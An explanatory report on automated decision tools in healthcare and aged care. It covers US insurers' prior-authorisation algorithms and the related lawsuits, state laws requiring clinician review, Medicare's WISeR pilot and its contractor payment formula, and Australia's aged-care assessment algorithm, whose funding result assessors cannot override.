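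Hospitals may seldom do this kind of checking. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Almost all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. This evidence is a little weaker than Yesil's conclusion that oversight disappears once a tool goes live, because some projects may have had oversight that their papers left out, and 12 studies are a small sample.

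A tool that was accurate at launch can become less accurate when a hospital changes its scanners or starts seeing different patients. The radiologists who use it every day might notice first, but only as a vague sense that its flags are getting worse. Yesil reports that the reviewers published a six-point checklist that runs from a tool's design to its maintenance. Someone also needs paid time to read the reasons radiologists record for their overrides.

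## Insurers' algorithms and the line between coverage and treatment

A hospital can't override an insurer's refusal to pay, even if it lets its radiologists override software. In the US, that refusal often comes before or during treatment, and insurers increasingly use software to help make the decision.

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, comes in two forms. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays private insurers a set amount per member, so an insurer keeps more money, within limits, when it spends less on care.

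### Medical necessity

Insurers generally pay only for care that is medically necessary. By law, Medicare doesn't cover care that is "not reasonable and necessary" for diagnosing or treating an illness or injury. Private contracts vary, but they typically define necessary care as care that a prudent doctor would provide under generally accepted standards and that suits the patient in type, amount and setting. Many also require that the care cost no more than an alternative likely to work as well. The American Medical Association's definition has no such requirement.

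A doctor and an insurer can therefore agree on all the facts about a patient and still disagree about what care is necessary. The doctor may think a fourth week of inpatient therapy is worthwhile, while the insurer thinks therapy at home would work nearly as well and cost much less.

Denying care as medically unnecessary is different from excluding it from coverage. A plan that doesn't cover hearing aids refuses them to every member without assessing whether any particular member needs them. When an insurer finds care medically unnecessary, it makes a judgment about the patient, usually against the advice of the practitioner treating her.

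### From request to appeal

Suppose a 78-year-old woman with a Medicare Advantage plan breaks her hip. After surgery, her doctor asks the insurer to pay for four weeks of nursing and daily physiotherapy in a skilled nursing facility.

| Step | What people do | What software may do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The doctor's staff send the diagnosis, the plan and the notes | Check whether the care needs approval; draft the request |
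| First review | The insurer's staff compare the request with its coverage criteria | Approve it at once or pass it to a person; predict how long she will need care |
| Denial | A clinician working for the insurer refuses payment | Recommend the refusal; draft the letter |
| Peer-to-peer review | Her doctor argues the case with the insurer's clinician, usually by phone | Summarise the file |
| Appeal | A different reviewer at the insurer looks again, then an outside body | Help either side to prepare its case |

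Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to decide urgent prior authorization requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven days, according to *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026), an evidence review by AcademyHealth, a professional body for health services researchers. If an insurer upholds its own refusal on appeal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer.

The insurer may also approve two weeks in the facility and then review the case again. A prediction of when the woman should be ready to leave matters most at that review, because the insurer can stop paying on two days' notice while she is still there.

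Some reviews happen only after treatment, when the insurer receives the bill. A refusal at that stage can't stop the care, but it may leave the patient or the practice with the cost.

### Does an insurer decide only what it pays for?

Insurers often reply to complaints that they make coverage decisions, not treatment decisions. The insurer doesn't examine the patient or forbid anyone to treat her. Her doctor can still recommend care that the insurer won't cover, and she can still buy it. Every insurance contract has limits, and nobody thinks an insurer must fund whatever a doctor suggests.

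Suppose the facility charges $400 a day, so four weeks cost $11,200, and the woman has $3,000 in savings. If the insurer refuses to pay, she can afford about a week. A richer patient with the same hip problem and the same refusal can stay for all four weeks. The insurer, rather than the doctor, therefore effectively controls the poorer woman's care but not the richer patient's.

Large studies find the same effect. AcademyHealth describes an analysis of Medicare drug plans by Brot-Goldberg and colleagues, which used the random assignment of low-income patients to plans with different restrictions. Patients whose plan restricted a drug were 26.8% less likely to get it, and about half of those who went without it because of the restriction took no drug in its place. In a study by Kyle and Keating, patients who were already stable on a cancer drug waited about ten days longer for their next refill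 when their plan began to require approval, and their odds of stopping the drug within four months rose sevenfold.

The US Supreme Court acknowledged in *Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000) that coverage and treatment decisions can be hard to separate. A doctor who part-owned a health plan made a patient with an inflamed abdomen wait eight days for a scan at a facility run by the plan's own doctors, and her appendix burst. The Court called such decisions "mixed" because the plan's coverage of a scan elsewhere depended on a medical judgment about whether she needed one immediately.

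The insurers' claim is right about legal authority but wrong about the effect on patients who can't pay for care themselves. That doesn't mean the practitioner should control the insurer's money, since every limit on coverage affects poorer patients this way. An insurer that pays for no more than 20 days for any patient is setting a budget. But if it says this woman needs no more than 20 days, it is contradicting her doctor on a clinical question, and it is reasonable to ask who examined the evidence and how well.

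### The funders' case

Insurers say they screen out care that is wasteful or harmful. An unnecessary operation exposes a patient to surgical risk at other members' expense. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, cites an estimate that 25% of US health spending is wasteful, but that figure includes fraud and much else that prior authorisation wouldn't catch.

Specific examples are more convincing. Traditional Medicare mostly paid for skin substitutes, which are bandage-like products for chronic wounds, without prior review. Its spending on them rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, AcademyHealth reports. Medicare Advantage insurers, which restricted them, spent about 93% less on similar patients. When Medicare began requiring approval for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides, spending on the rides fell by 77% and total Medicare spending per patient fell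 by 2.4% a year. Researchers found no worsening in the measures of access and health they tracked.

Medicare chose those rides because their misuse was well documented, so the results may not carry over to ordinary care. Insurers require review for many more services. One large insurer's rules, applied to traditional Medicare, would have required review of a quarter of its spending on outpatient and doctors' services.

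Insurers also argue that common criteria make care more consistent. This argument has some merit because doctors' habits vary so much. But two insurers can apply different criteria to the same patient, and federal inspectors found that Medicare Advantage plans that used outside review contractors refused more requests than plans that did their own reviews.

Another argument for software is its speed. A program can approve a simple request in seconds, and insurers have promised real-time electronic decisions by 2027, although eight companies that signed the wider reform pledge declined that part. But deadlines and fast software don't make the decisions more accurate. An insurer can comply with the new time limits by refusing the same requests in three days instead of two weeks.

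Finally, money that an insurer doesn't spend on care can reduce premiums or pay for extra benefits. In the study of Medicare drug plans, restrictions saved about $96 per patient a year and cost the plans about $10 in paperwork. When Congress considered limiting prior authorisation in Medicare Advantage in 2022, its budget office estimated that the change would cost roughly $16 billion over ten years. But these estimates leave out staff time in doctors' offices and any harm to patients, and insurers can keep part of the savings.

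### The practitioners' case

Practitioners reply that prior authorisation delays necessary care and takes time they could spend with patients. In the American Medical Association's surveys, physicians report about 40 requests a week each, which take them and their staff 13 hours. In 2024, 29% reported that prior authorisation had led to a serious adverse event for a patient. Long delays very likely harm some patients, but this figure is weak evidence of how often, since it depends on the memories of people who oppose the policy, and one event in years of practice is enough for a "yes".

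The figures for Medicare Advantage don't depend on anyone's memory. AcademyHealth gives the 2024 total and percentages, from which the approximate numbers follow.

| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | | 53 million |
| Requests denied | 7.7% of requests | 4.1 million |
| Denials appealed | 11.5% of denials | 470,000 |
| Denials overturned | 80.7% of appeals | 380,000 |

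The 80.7% success rate for appeals is not the insurers' error rate, though critics often quote it as if it were. Patients and doctors tend to appeal when they have a strong case, and some win only because they send better paperwork the second time. The overturned denials made up about 9% of all denials, and about 3.6 million were never reviewed again.

An audit of a random sample avoids this problem. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department found that 13% of the denied prior authorisation requests it reviewed met Medicare's coverage rules. If the same share applied in 2024, insurers wrongly refused about 530,000 requests. That would be only 1% of all requests, which helps to explain why insurers think the system works well and doctors disagree.

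Denials are much more common for care after a hospital stay. In June 2026, the inspector general reported that insurers refused 54% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation facilities and 65% of those for long-term care hospitals. When patients or providers appealed a refusal of skilled nursing care, insurers overturned it 95% of the time. The best-known lawsuit over an insurer's algorithm is also about skilled nursing care.

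### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

nH Predict is a tool from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. According to the complaint in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in November 2023, it compares a patient with the records of about six million earlier ones and predicts how long she will need care and when she should leave.

#### What the plaintiffs allege

The plaintiffs, Medicare Advantage members and their families, allege that UnitedHealth used the predictions in place of doctors' judgment to stop paying for nursing care, and that naviHealth disciplined staff who departed from the predictions. Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying after less than three weeks of therapy, and his family paid $12,000–14,000 a month until he died the next year. If that is accurate, the Lokkens, like the richer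 patient above, could pay for care that UnitedHealth would not cover.

The complaint also alleges that the tool's error rate is over 90%, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of members appeal. If so, nobody knows how many of the other 99.8% had a good case. The inspector general's 95% figure covered refusals of admission by many insurers, so a high reversal rate isn't unique to nH Predict.

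UnitedHealth denies that it uses the tool to make coverage decisions.

#### What the court has decided

No court has found that nH Predict denied anyone care. Judge John Tunheim held that federal law pre-empted several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, but allowed claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. These depend on documents in which UnitedHealth told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide. The case is therefore about whether UnitedHealth kept that promise. The plaintiffs might win even if every prediction was accurate, but an insurer that had promised less might be harder to sue.

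In March 2026 the plaintiffs won access to much of the evidence they wanted. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, what savings the company expected, and how it evaluated and paid the staff who made recommendations. The company doesn't have to hand over the source code, the underlying data or the medical guidelines. That may matter little, because the dispute is over how staff used the predictions, not how the software calculated them.

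In the same order, the magistrate judge cited a Senate investigation as confirming that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase suggests that they contributed, but the company might also have tightened its human reviews at the same time. The judge also accepted evidence that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation facilities or long-term care hospitals. Insurers as a group deny more than half of the requests for those, so denial rates can evidently be high without this tool.

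The judge deferred the central question of whether UnitedHealth used the tool to make coverage decisions. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for treating the case as a class action. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence to the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance.

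### Cigna and PxDx

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is much simpler. It checks the code for a test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses that Cigna thinks justify it. If they don't match, the software marks the claim for refusal and a Cigna doctor signs off on the refusal. PxDx applies a fixed rule of a kind that existed long before modern AI, although people often describe the case as one about AI.

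In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The plaintiffs in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* allege in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that Cigna's doctors used the system to refuse claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". They say California law requires each claim to be examined individually.

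Cigna called the suit "baseless". Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that, according to the company, only a small subset of services go through PxDx and, as far as it could tell, the insurance claims in the complaint had not. Cigna has also said that PxDx can't deny care because it runs only after patients have been treated. That is a better defence than UnitedHealth would have for ending a stay in a nursing facility, but a patient who is unexpectedly billed for one test may refuse the next.

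Judge Dale Drozd ruled that some claims against Cigna came too late and, after a Cigna doctor gave evidence about their cases, that three plaintiffs couldn't sue over PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. He let the rest of the case continue. Another plaintiff left under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) dated 12 August, so two remain. By late August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the parties had agreed to share witness interviews with a second PxDx case in Connecticut, according to another *Joint Stipulation* (2026). No court has yet decided whether Cigna's doctors reviewed the insurance claims properly.

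### Rules on who may refuse

#### Medicare Advantage

A 2023 federal rule requires Medicare Advantage insurers to apply traditional Medicare's coverage rules rather than their own stricter ones. Insurers must decide medical necessity from each patient's circumstances, including medical history, the doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. Before an insurer refuses care as unnecessary, a doctor or other health professional with suitable expertise must review the case.

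In February 2024, CMS issued guidance on how this rule applies to software. An insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital, but it has to look at her actual condition, not just the prediction, before ending her coverage. What the Lokken plaintiffs allege UnitedHealth did would probably break this rule today. But their surviving claims rest on their contracts, and enforcing the rule is mostly up to CMS.

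Insurers must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, but they don't have to follow it.

#### California and other states

Under California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, insurers' software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do that, and they must first consider the treating practitioner's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers also can't use tools that rely solely on data about groups of patients. They may still let software approve requests by itself, which makes sense because an unnecessary approval costs money but doesn't keep a patient from care.

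Other states followed with different wording.

| State | Law | Rule on refusals for medical necessity | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | SB 815 | An automated system may not make the decision, even partly | September 2025 |
| Maryland | HB 820 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care | October 2025 |
| Nebraska | LB 77 | AI may not be the sole basis | January 2026 |
| Arizona | HB 2175 | A medical director must review each case and use independent judgment | July 2026 |

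If a reviewer reads the software's recommendation, glances at the file and agrees, the insurer could argue that it complies with the law in Nebraska. The same practice would be risky in Texas, because the software would arguably have made part of the decision.

None of these laws applies to every patient in its state. Federal law largely exempts self-funded employer health plans from state insurance rules, and these plans cover most Americans who have insurance through work. Medicare Advantage is mostly exempt as well, so SB 1120 wouldn't protect a Californian in Gene Lokken's position.

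#### Attempts at federal pre-emption

Some politicians want to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a draft national law to replace them.

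An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Laws like SB 1120 may also be harder to challenge than general AI laws, because Congress has long left insurance regulation mostly to the states. A broadly worded federal statute could still override them unless it exempted insurance.

### A reviewer who works for the insurer

The federal rule and most of these state laws rely on a licensed professional at the insurer, as does the American Medical Association's June 2026 policy against substituting AI for physician review. How much protection does that professional provide?

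An insurer's physician reviewer can notice some of the software's mistakes, such as a request filed under the wrong diagnosis, but her medical training is useful only if she has time to apply it. The patient's doctor can also argue with her, and a medical board might be able to discipline her. However, she hasn't met the patient, and her employer saves money when she denies a request.

None of these laws sets a minimum time for review. If a reviewer costs her employer $150 an hour, a refusal that takes her 1.2 seconds costs 5 cents, and one that takes ten minutes costs $25. If she had to spend the ten minutes, the insurer would have no financial reason to refuse a $20 blood test, but it would still have one to refuse a $400 day in a nursing facility. Requiring serious review would therefore mostly prevent automatic refusals of inexpensive care, like those alleged against Cigna, and would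 do less for patients with expensive needs.

Automation bias can affect insurers' reviewers too. Regulators could test for it by inserting wrong recommendations into reviewers' queues. They could also publish each insurer's denial and reversal rates by type of care, and forbid insurers to reward reviewers for denials.

A reviewer outside the insurer would be more independent. Patients can already appeal to outside reviewers, but few denials get that far. A stronger rule would automatically send certain refusals to an outside clinician before they take effect. For example, if a patient were partway through a nursing stay, the insurer could have to keep paying until that clinician had decided. This would cost money and fund some unnecessary days, so it is easiest to justify where insurers lose nearly all their appeals.

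The treating practitioner shouldn't simply take over the reviewer's job, because she may earn money from the care she recommends. For example, companies that made skin substitutes and practitioners who used them made a lot of money when nobody reviewed that care.

### WISeR

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026, CMS began a six-year trial, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies, mostly technology firms, review requests for more than a dozen services, including steroid injections for back pain and, in some regions, skin substitutes. CMS encourages the companies to use AI.

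#### Who may refuse

Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a contractor must have a clinician review a request before refusing it, but can approve one without that review. Contractors should normally answer within three days, or two in urgent cases. A doctor whose request is refused can resubmit it any number of times and can ask to speak to a clinician with expertise in the condition. Doctors who make at least ten requests and get 90% of them approved can earn an exemption from review.

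A doctor can also skip the request, treat the patient and submit the claim, which the contractor reviews before Medicare pays. But if she treats the patient after a refusal, Medicare will deny the claim, and only then can she or the patient use Medicare's formal appeals. Patients may therefore never reach an appeal if they can't risk the bill or their doctor won't risk going unpaid.

#### How contractors earn money

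A contractor earns nothing for an approval. For each refusal that stands, CMS starts with the average Medicare payment for that service in the area. It reduces that amount to account for refusals that Medicare would have made anyway, pays the contractor 25% of what remains, and then adjusts the payment for quality.

If the average payment is $1,000 and the discount is 10%, the contractor gets 25% of $900, or $225, per refusal. The worst possible quality score reduces that by 10% to $202.50, so poor quality costs the contractor at most $22.50 per refusal.

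CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that other features discourage wrong refusals. The contractor loses its payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. It is paid only once per patient and service, and it bears the cost of every resubmission. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or end a contract.

These measures discourage contractors from refusing a patient whose doctor will persist, but they do much less to protect a patient whose doctor gives up. The contractor then keeps its $225 even if the refusal was wrong, unless an audit catches it. Medicare's usual claims contractors are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews and get no share of savings. CMS could have removed much of this problem by paying WISeR's contractors a flat fee per accurate decision.

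#### Results so far

The first study of WISeR, published in *JAMA* in October 2026 by Hannah Neprash, Michael Barnett and colleagues, used electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected from trends elsewhere, and about 20% fewer of the other targeted services. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but then left out did not change significantly, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. WISeR therefore probably caused the drop.

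The effect on injections weakened from about 21% in the first quarter to about 9% in the second. Barnett suggests in Brown University's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) that doctors may be adapting quickly, in which case the programme could add a lot of paperwork while changing little about who gets care. For the other services, the effect weakened only slightly, from 21% to 18%.

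The study can't show whether patients needed the care they missed, as Neprash acknowledges. It also compares prior authorisation with no prior authorisation, so it doesn't show whether AI made the reviews better or worse.

Some of the early decisions may have involved little review. According to records that EFF, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS, Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, warned the agency about a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would automatically approve every request until it was. If Innovaccer did so, any early drop in Ohio would be due to doctors being put off by the process, not to refused requests.

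The records also show that two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. A high refusal rate was to be expected because CMS chose services it suspected were overused and doctors were new to the paperwork, but the rate was still far above the 7.7% in Medicare Advantage. One request went unanswered for 83 days, and doctors described patients crying from pain while they waited.

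Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that CMS itself complained to four of the six contractors. In February, CMS told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, and it questioned Zyter, in Arizona, after learning that the company had sent no decision letters. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start, and said its clinical reviews weren't affected. An April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals used to complete in about two weeks.

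These problems came from a rushed launch and some may already be gone, but the incentive to refuse will remain as long as the payment formula stays in place.

#### Attempts in Congress to stop it

In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some Medicare claims to the companies. It found that CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress before the programme began.

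Senator Ron Wyden then proposed a resolution to repeal WISeR. In July the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking it up (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). WISeR has also met Republican opposition. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR or anything like it in traditional Medicare.

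That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the programme running. Opponents will soon have another chance to end it, because the law expires on 11 December 2026 and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. Ending WISeR would free doctors in six states from these reviews, but it would not affect patients in Medicare Advantage, whose insurers made about 53 million such decisions in 2024.

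## Australia's aged care algorithm, which assessors cannot override

In Support at Home, the Australian government's programme of subsidised care for older people living in their own homes, a trained assessor finds out what the person needs and an algorithm then sets the funding. Since 1 November 2025, assessors have had no legal power to change the algorithm's result, even when they think it is clinically wrong. In much of the US, by contrast, an insurer needs a clinician to sign a refusal, though the clinician may review it only briefly.

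### How the Integrated Assessment Tool works

The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) combines a digital questionnaire with algorithms. The assessor asks about things such as mobility, memory and everyday tasks, and later questions depend on earlier answers. For more detail, the assessor can add any of 11 clinically validated scales, such as a short memory test. An assessment can take up to three hours if the person has complex needs. Officials told a Senate hearing that about 24% of assessments take place by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

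One algorithm uses the answers to assign the person to one of eight funding levels. At launch these ranged from about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year, and level 4 provided about A$7,700 more than level 3. A separate algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money. Someone at the right level but in too low a category may go without care for months.

The assessor can also type notes into free-text fields, but the algorithms don't use them. The notes do help her write a support plan afterwards, as officials said, but the plan can only divide up the money the person gets. In the hypothetical case of the 82-year-old man, a note that his daughter is about to move away would not get him more hours of help unless a scored question also covered it.

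#### Assessors and delegates

The assessor does the interview, and an official called an assessment delegate then approves the care and the funding level. Many assessors are nurses or allied health professionals, but others have no clinical licence. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care assessor portal user guide 10* (2026), clinical delegates can approve every kind of care, while non-clinical delegates can approve only entry-level home support, assistive technology and home modifications. So only a clinical delegate can approve one of the eight funding levels, and the delegate can't change it.

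At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, a department official, replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. She described the human decision as running the algorithm and confirming that the answers describe the person accurately. Although the delegate has formal authority over the level, they have no effective control of it.

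#### Fixed rules that came from data

HelloCare's *Algorithms overriding clinicians* (2025) reports that the department insists the tool is not AI because the classification follows rules set out in the Aged Care Rules 2025. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* also calls it a "rules-based algorithm". Yet the department's talking points describe the algorithm as "built on data" from more than 22,000 assessments.

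Both descriptions can be right, because analysts can work out from data how much each answer should count and a government can then fix those weights in law. The label matters little to the older person, who gets an automated decision either way. People can usually read fixed rules, but for most of the first year the public had no adequate explanation of how answers determined a level.

### How the override disappeared

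Sources give different dates for the end of the override, mainly because the government made the decision long before assessors heard about it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Assessors try the tool on actors playing older people, with an override available |
| April 2023 | A three-month live trial begins and collects 22,002 assessments |
| Before the May 2024 budget | The government decides to remove the override |
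| May 2025 | Guidance tells assessors they may accept or adjust the tool's results |
| 31 October 2025 | The department plans to tell assessors about the new limits |
| 1 November 2025 | Support at Home and the new Aged Care Act take effect |

Officials told the Senate that the decision to stop assessors adjusting results was made in 2024, and The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* also traces it to that year's budget process. Trade publications dated it to between May and November 2025, when the instructions to assessors changed. It is unclear why the department was still telling assessors in May 2025 that they could adjust results, a year after ministers had decided otherwise.

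*FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of papers released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing under freedom of information law, shows how the department planned to announce the limits on overrides. A message drafted for 31 October, the day before launch, said that the new assessment manual would "clarify" when assessors could override the tool. They could still do so to recommend short-term help, such as restorative or end-of-life care, or a move to residential care, but not to change an ongoing home support level, for instance from 3 to 4. This reversed the May guidance. The department planned to brief the assessment organisations' operational managers in the week after launch.

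The tool still had an override button, according to HelloCare, but the law stops assessors from using it to change a funding level.

The 2023 trial didn't test a system without an override. Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the trial data for the department, wrote that judging whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker was outside its scope. It had assumed that the classification would at first run alongside funding assessments without determining funding, and it considered such a period prudent for any system meant to allocate money. At the time, the department still planned to use further testing to help decide how much final responsibility a person would keep.

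### The department's case

The department's main argument is that the old system was unfair. Greg Pugh, the official in charge of home support, told the Senate that people with similar clinical needs got very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20–25% of home care packages at the highest of the four levels then in use, but up to 60% in some jurisdictions. A gap that wide is hard to explain by need alone, even if older people are frailer in some places than in others. Doctors' treatment habits vary in a similar way, so assessors' judgments probably vary too.

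Pugh also argued that some people had been allocated more than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion in unspent package funds. This is weaker evidence, because people may leave money unspent when no care worker is available nearby or when they are saving it for a bad month.

Funds are also limited, and thousands of people are waiting. If an assessor gives one person more funding than they need, someone else may wait longer for care. This is a serious argument for some central control over funding levels.

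The algorithm guarantees the same level only for the same answers, but two assessors may record different answers for the same person, especially if one visits him at home and the other phones. To measure the system's consistency, the department would have to have two assessors assess the same people and compare the resulting levels.

As evidence of testing, the department cites the 22,000 live trial assessments and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to adjust the classification algorithm. Such data can show how answers are distributed across the population, but not whether anyone got enough care. The trial also collected little data on some measures. Fewer than 3% of participants, at most 660 people, completed each of the two incontinence scales and the depression scale, probably because most people didn't meet the criteria for them. Assessors seldom used the memory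 tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to.

#### Wrong inputs or wrong outputs

When newspapers reported cases of people getting too little care, the department replied that the algorithm relies on assessors first documenting their advice in the tool. Independent MP Monique Ryan objected that an assessor's input might be right and the algorithm's output "entirely wrong", according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*.

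Assessors can make mistakes and the tool itself can be flawed, and these errors need different remedies. If an assessor ticks the wrong box for walking, someone can correct the answer and run the algorithm again. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) explains that the government made such corrections easier in June 2026 but still allowed no override of the result. If the tool leaves out something important, or gives it too little weight, an assessor can answer every question correctly and still get the wrong level. She can then get the person more care only by entering false answers. Honest staff may be tempted to do this, which would also spoil the data the department needs to improve the tool.

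### Evidence that some results are wrong

The most specific criticism comes from the Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine, which wrote to ministers on 1 April 2026 that the tool "insufficiently captures frailty", which it called the leading predictor of hospitalisation and death in older Australians. The society also said the tool under-recognises poor sight and hearing, misses early nutritional risks and fails to screen properly for elder abuse. These criticisms concern what the tool measures, so more careful data entry wouldn't resolve them. Two months later the department had been in touch with the society but hadn't yet met it, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*.

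Some of the people who helped design the tool are also unhappy. HelloCare reports that former members of its working group say the department didn't consult widely before restricting overrides. Officials have admitted they held no consultation on the final algorithm. Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* mentions an expert who helped design the system and now criticises it. It also points out that the errors of the 11 scales compound when assessors use them together.

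Suppose each scale gives the right result 95% of the time and the errors are independent. The chance that all 11 are right is then 0.95 to the power of 11, or about 57%. This overstates the problem, because most people don't need all 11 scales and many small errors won't change a person's funding level. But it shows why validating each scale separately doesn't validate the resulting funding level.

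HelloCare describes a woman with vascular dementia and other illnesses who needed care around the clock, but whom the tool classed as having no impairment. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr raised the case of someone with motor neurone disease who had sought more support. That disease usually gets worse quickly, so a score based on what a person can do this week may understate what they will need in three months. A clinician who knows the disease could allow for that. Cases like these show that bad results happen, but not how often, and an outsider usually can't tell whether the assessor or the algorithm was at fault.

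#### What review figures can show

Pugh told senators in June 2026 that assessors had completed 212,549 assessments since 1 November and that only 0.5% of people, or roughly 1,060, had asked for a review. He also said assessors' most common complaint was less about the outcome than about being unable to override it.

Neither point is very reassuring. Few people challenge official decisions even when they have a good case, as the American insurance figures show, and many of these applicants are ill or have dementia. The assessors presumably want an override because they disagree with some of the outcomes.

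By the time of the earlier hearing, the department had received about 800 requests for internal review and finished 181. It changed the decision in 24 of those, or 13%. Like the success rate of American insurance appeals, this figure doesn't measure how often decisions are wrong. The reviews may also miss many errors, because reviewers have to follow the same rules as the delegate. They can presumably correct a wrong answer in the assessment, but not change the level the algorithm assigns when the answers are right. Officials couldn't say how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's result.

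The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* cites an investigation by the television programme *Four Corners*, which found that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care they had been assessed as needing. These deaths in the queue are a good reason to take the priority algorithm seriously. But they happened before the new rules took effect, so the figure is misleading as evidence about the loss of the override.

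### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry into the tool in April 2026 and published the results on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors had no authority to replace a decision they thought clinically inappropriate, and public information didn't adequately explain how their answers produced a result. The Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box".

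The Ombudsman also found that the department hadn't complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. Robodebt was an unlawful scheme in which the government used automated income calculations to demand money from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The commission recommended that people affected by automated decisions receive a plain-language explanation and have a way to seek review, and that the business rules and algorithms be available to the public. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

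On 6 October, less than three weeks before the Ombudsman reported, the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but wasn't yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. Whether they can is a good test of transparency. If a university could enter a set of answers and get the same level as the department, it could also change one answer at a time to see how much frailty or dementia affects the level.

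#### What nobody has tested

The Ombudsman didn't test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, so the finding of unreasonable administration doesn't show that the algorithm is inaccurate. The finding would stand even if the algorithm were right for 99% of people, because the other 1% would have no proper remedy.

But the department can't claim that the algorithm has been shown to work either. The Ombudsman pointed out that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

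The missing study wouldn't be especially hard. Researchers could pick 400 recently assessed people at random and have two experienced clinicians visit each of them separately, without knowing the algorithm's level. If both clinicians disagreed with the algorithm in the same direction for 10% of the people, the true figure would probably lie between 7% and 13%. The study would also show how often the clinicians disagreed with each other, which is the department's worry. The clinicians could rank people by need better than they could decide how much money each should get, since the amount depends partly on what taxpayers will fund.

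### Parliament and the government's response

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to it, and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

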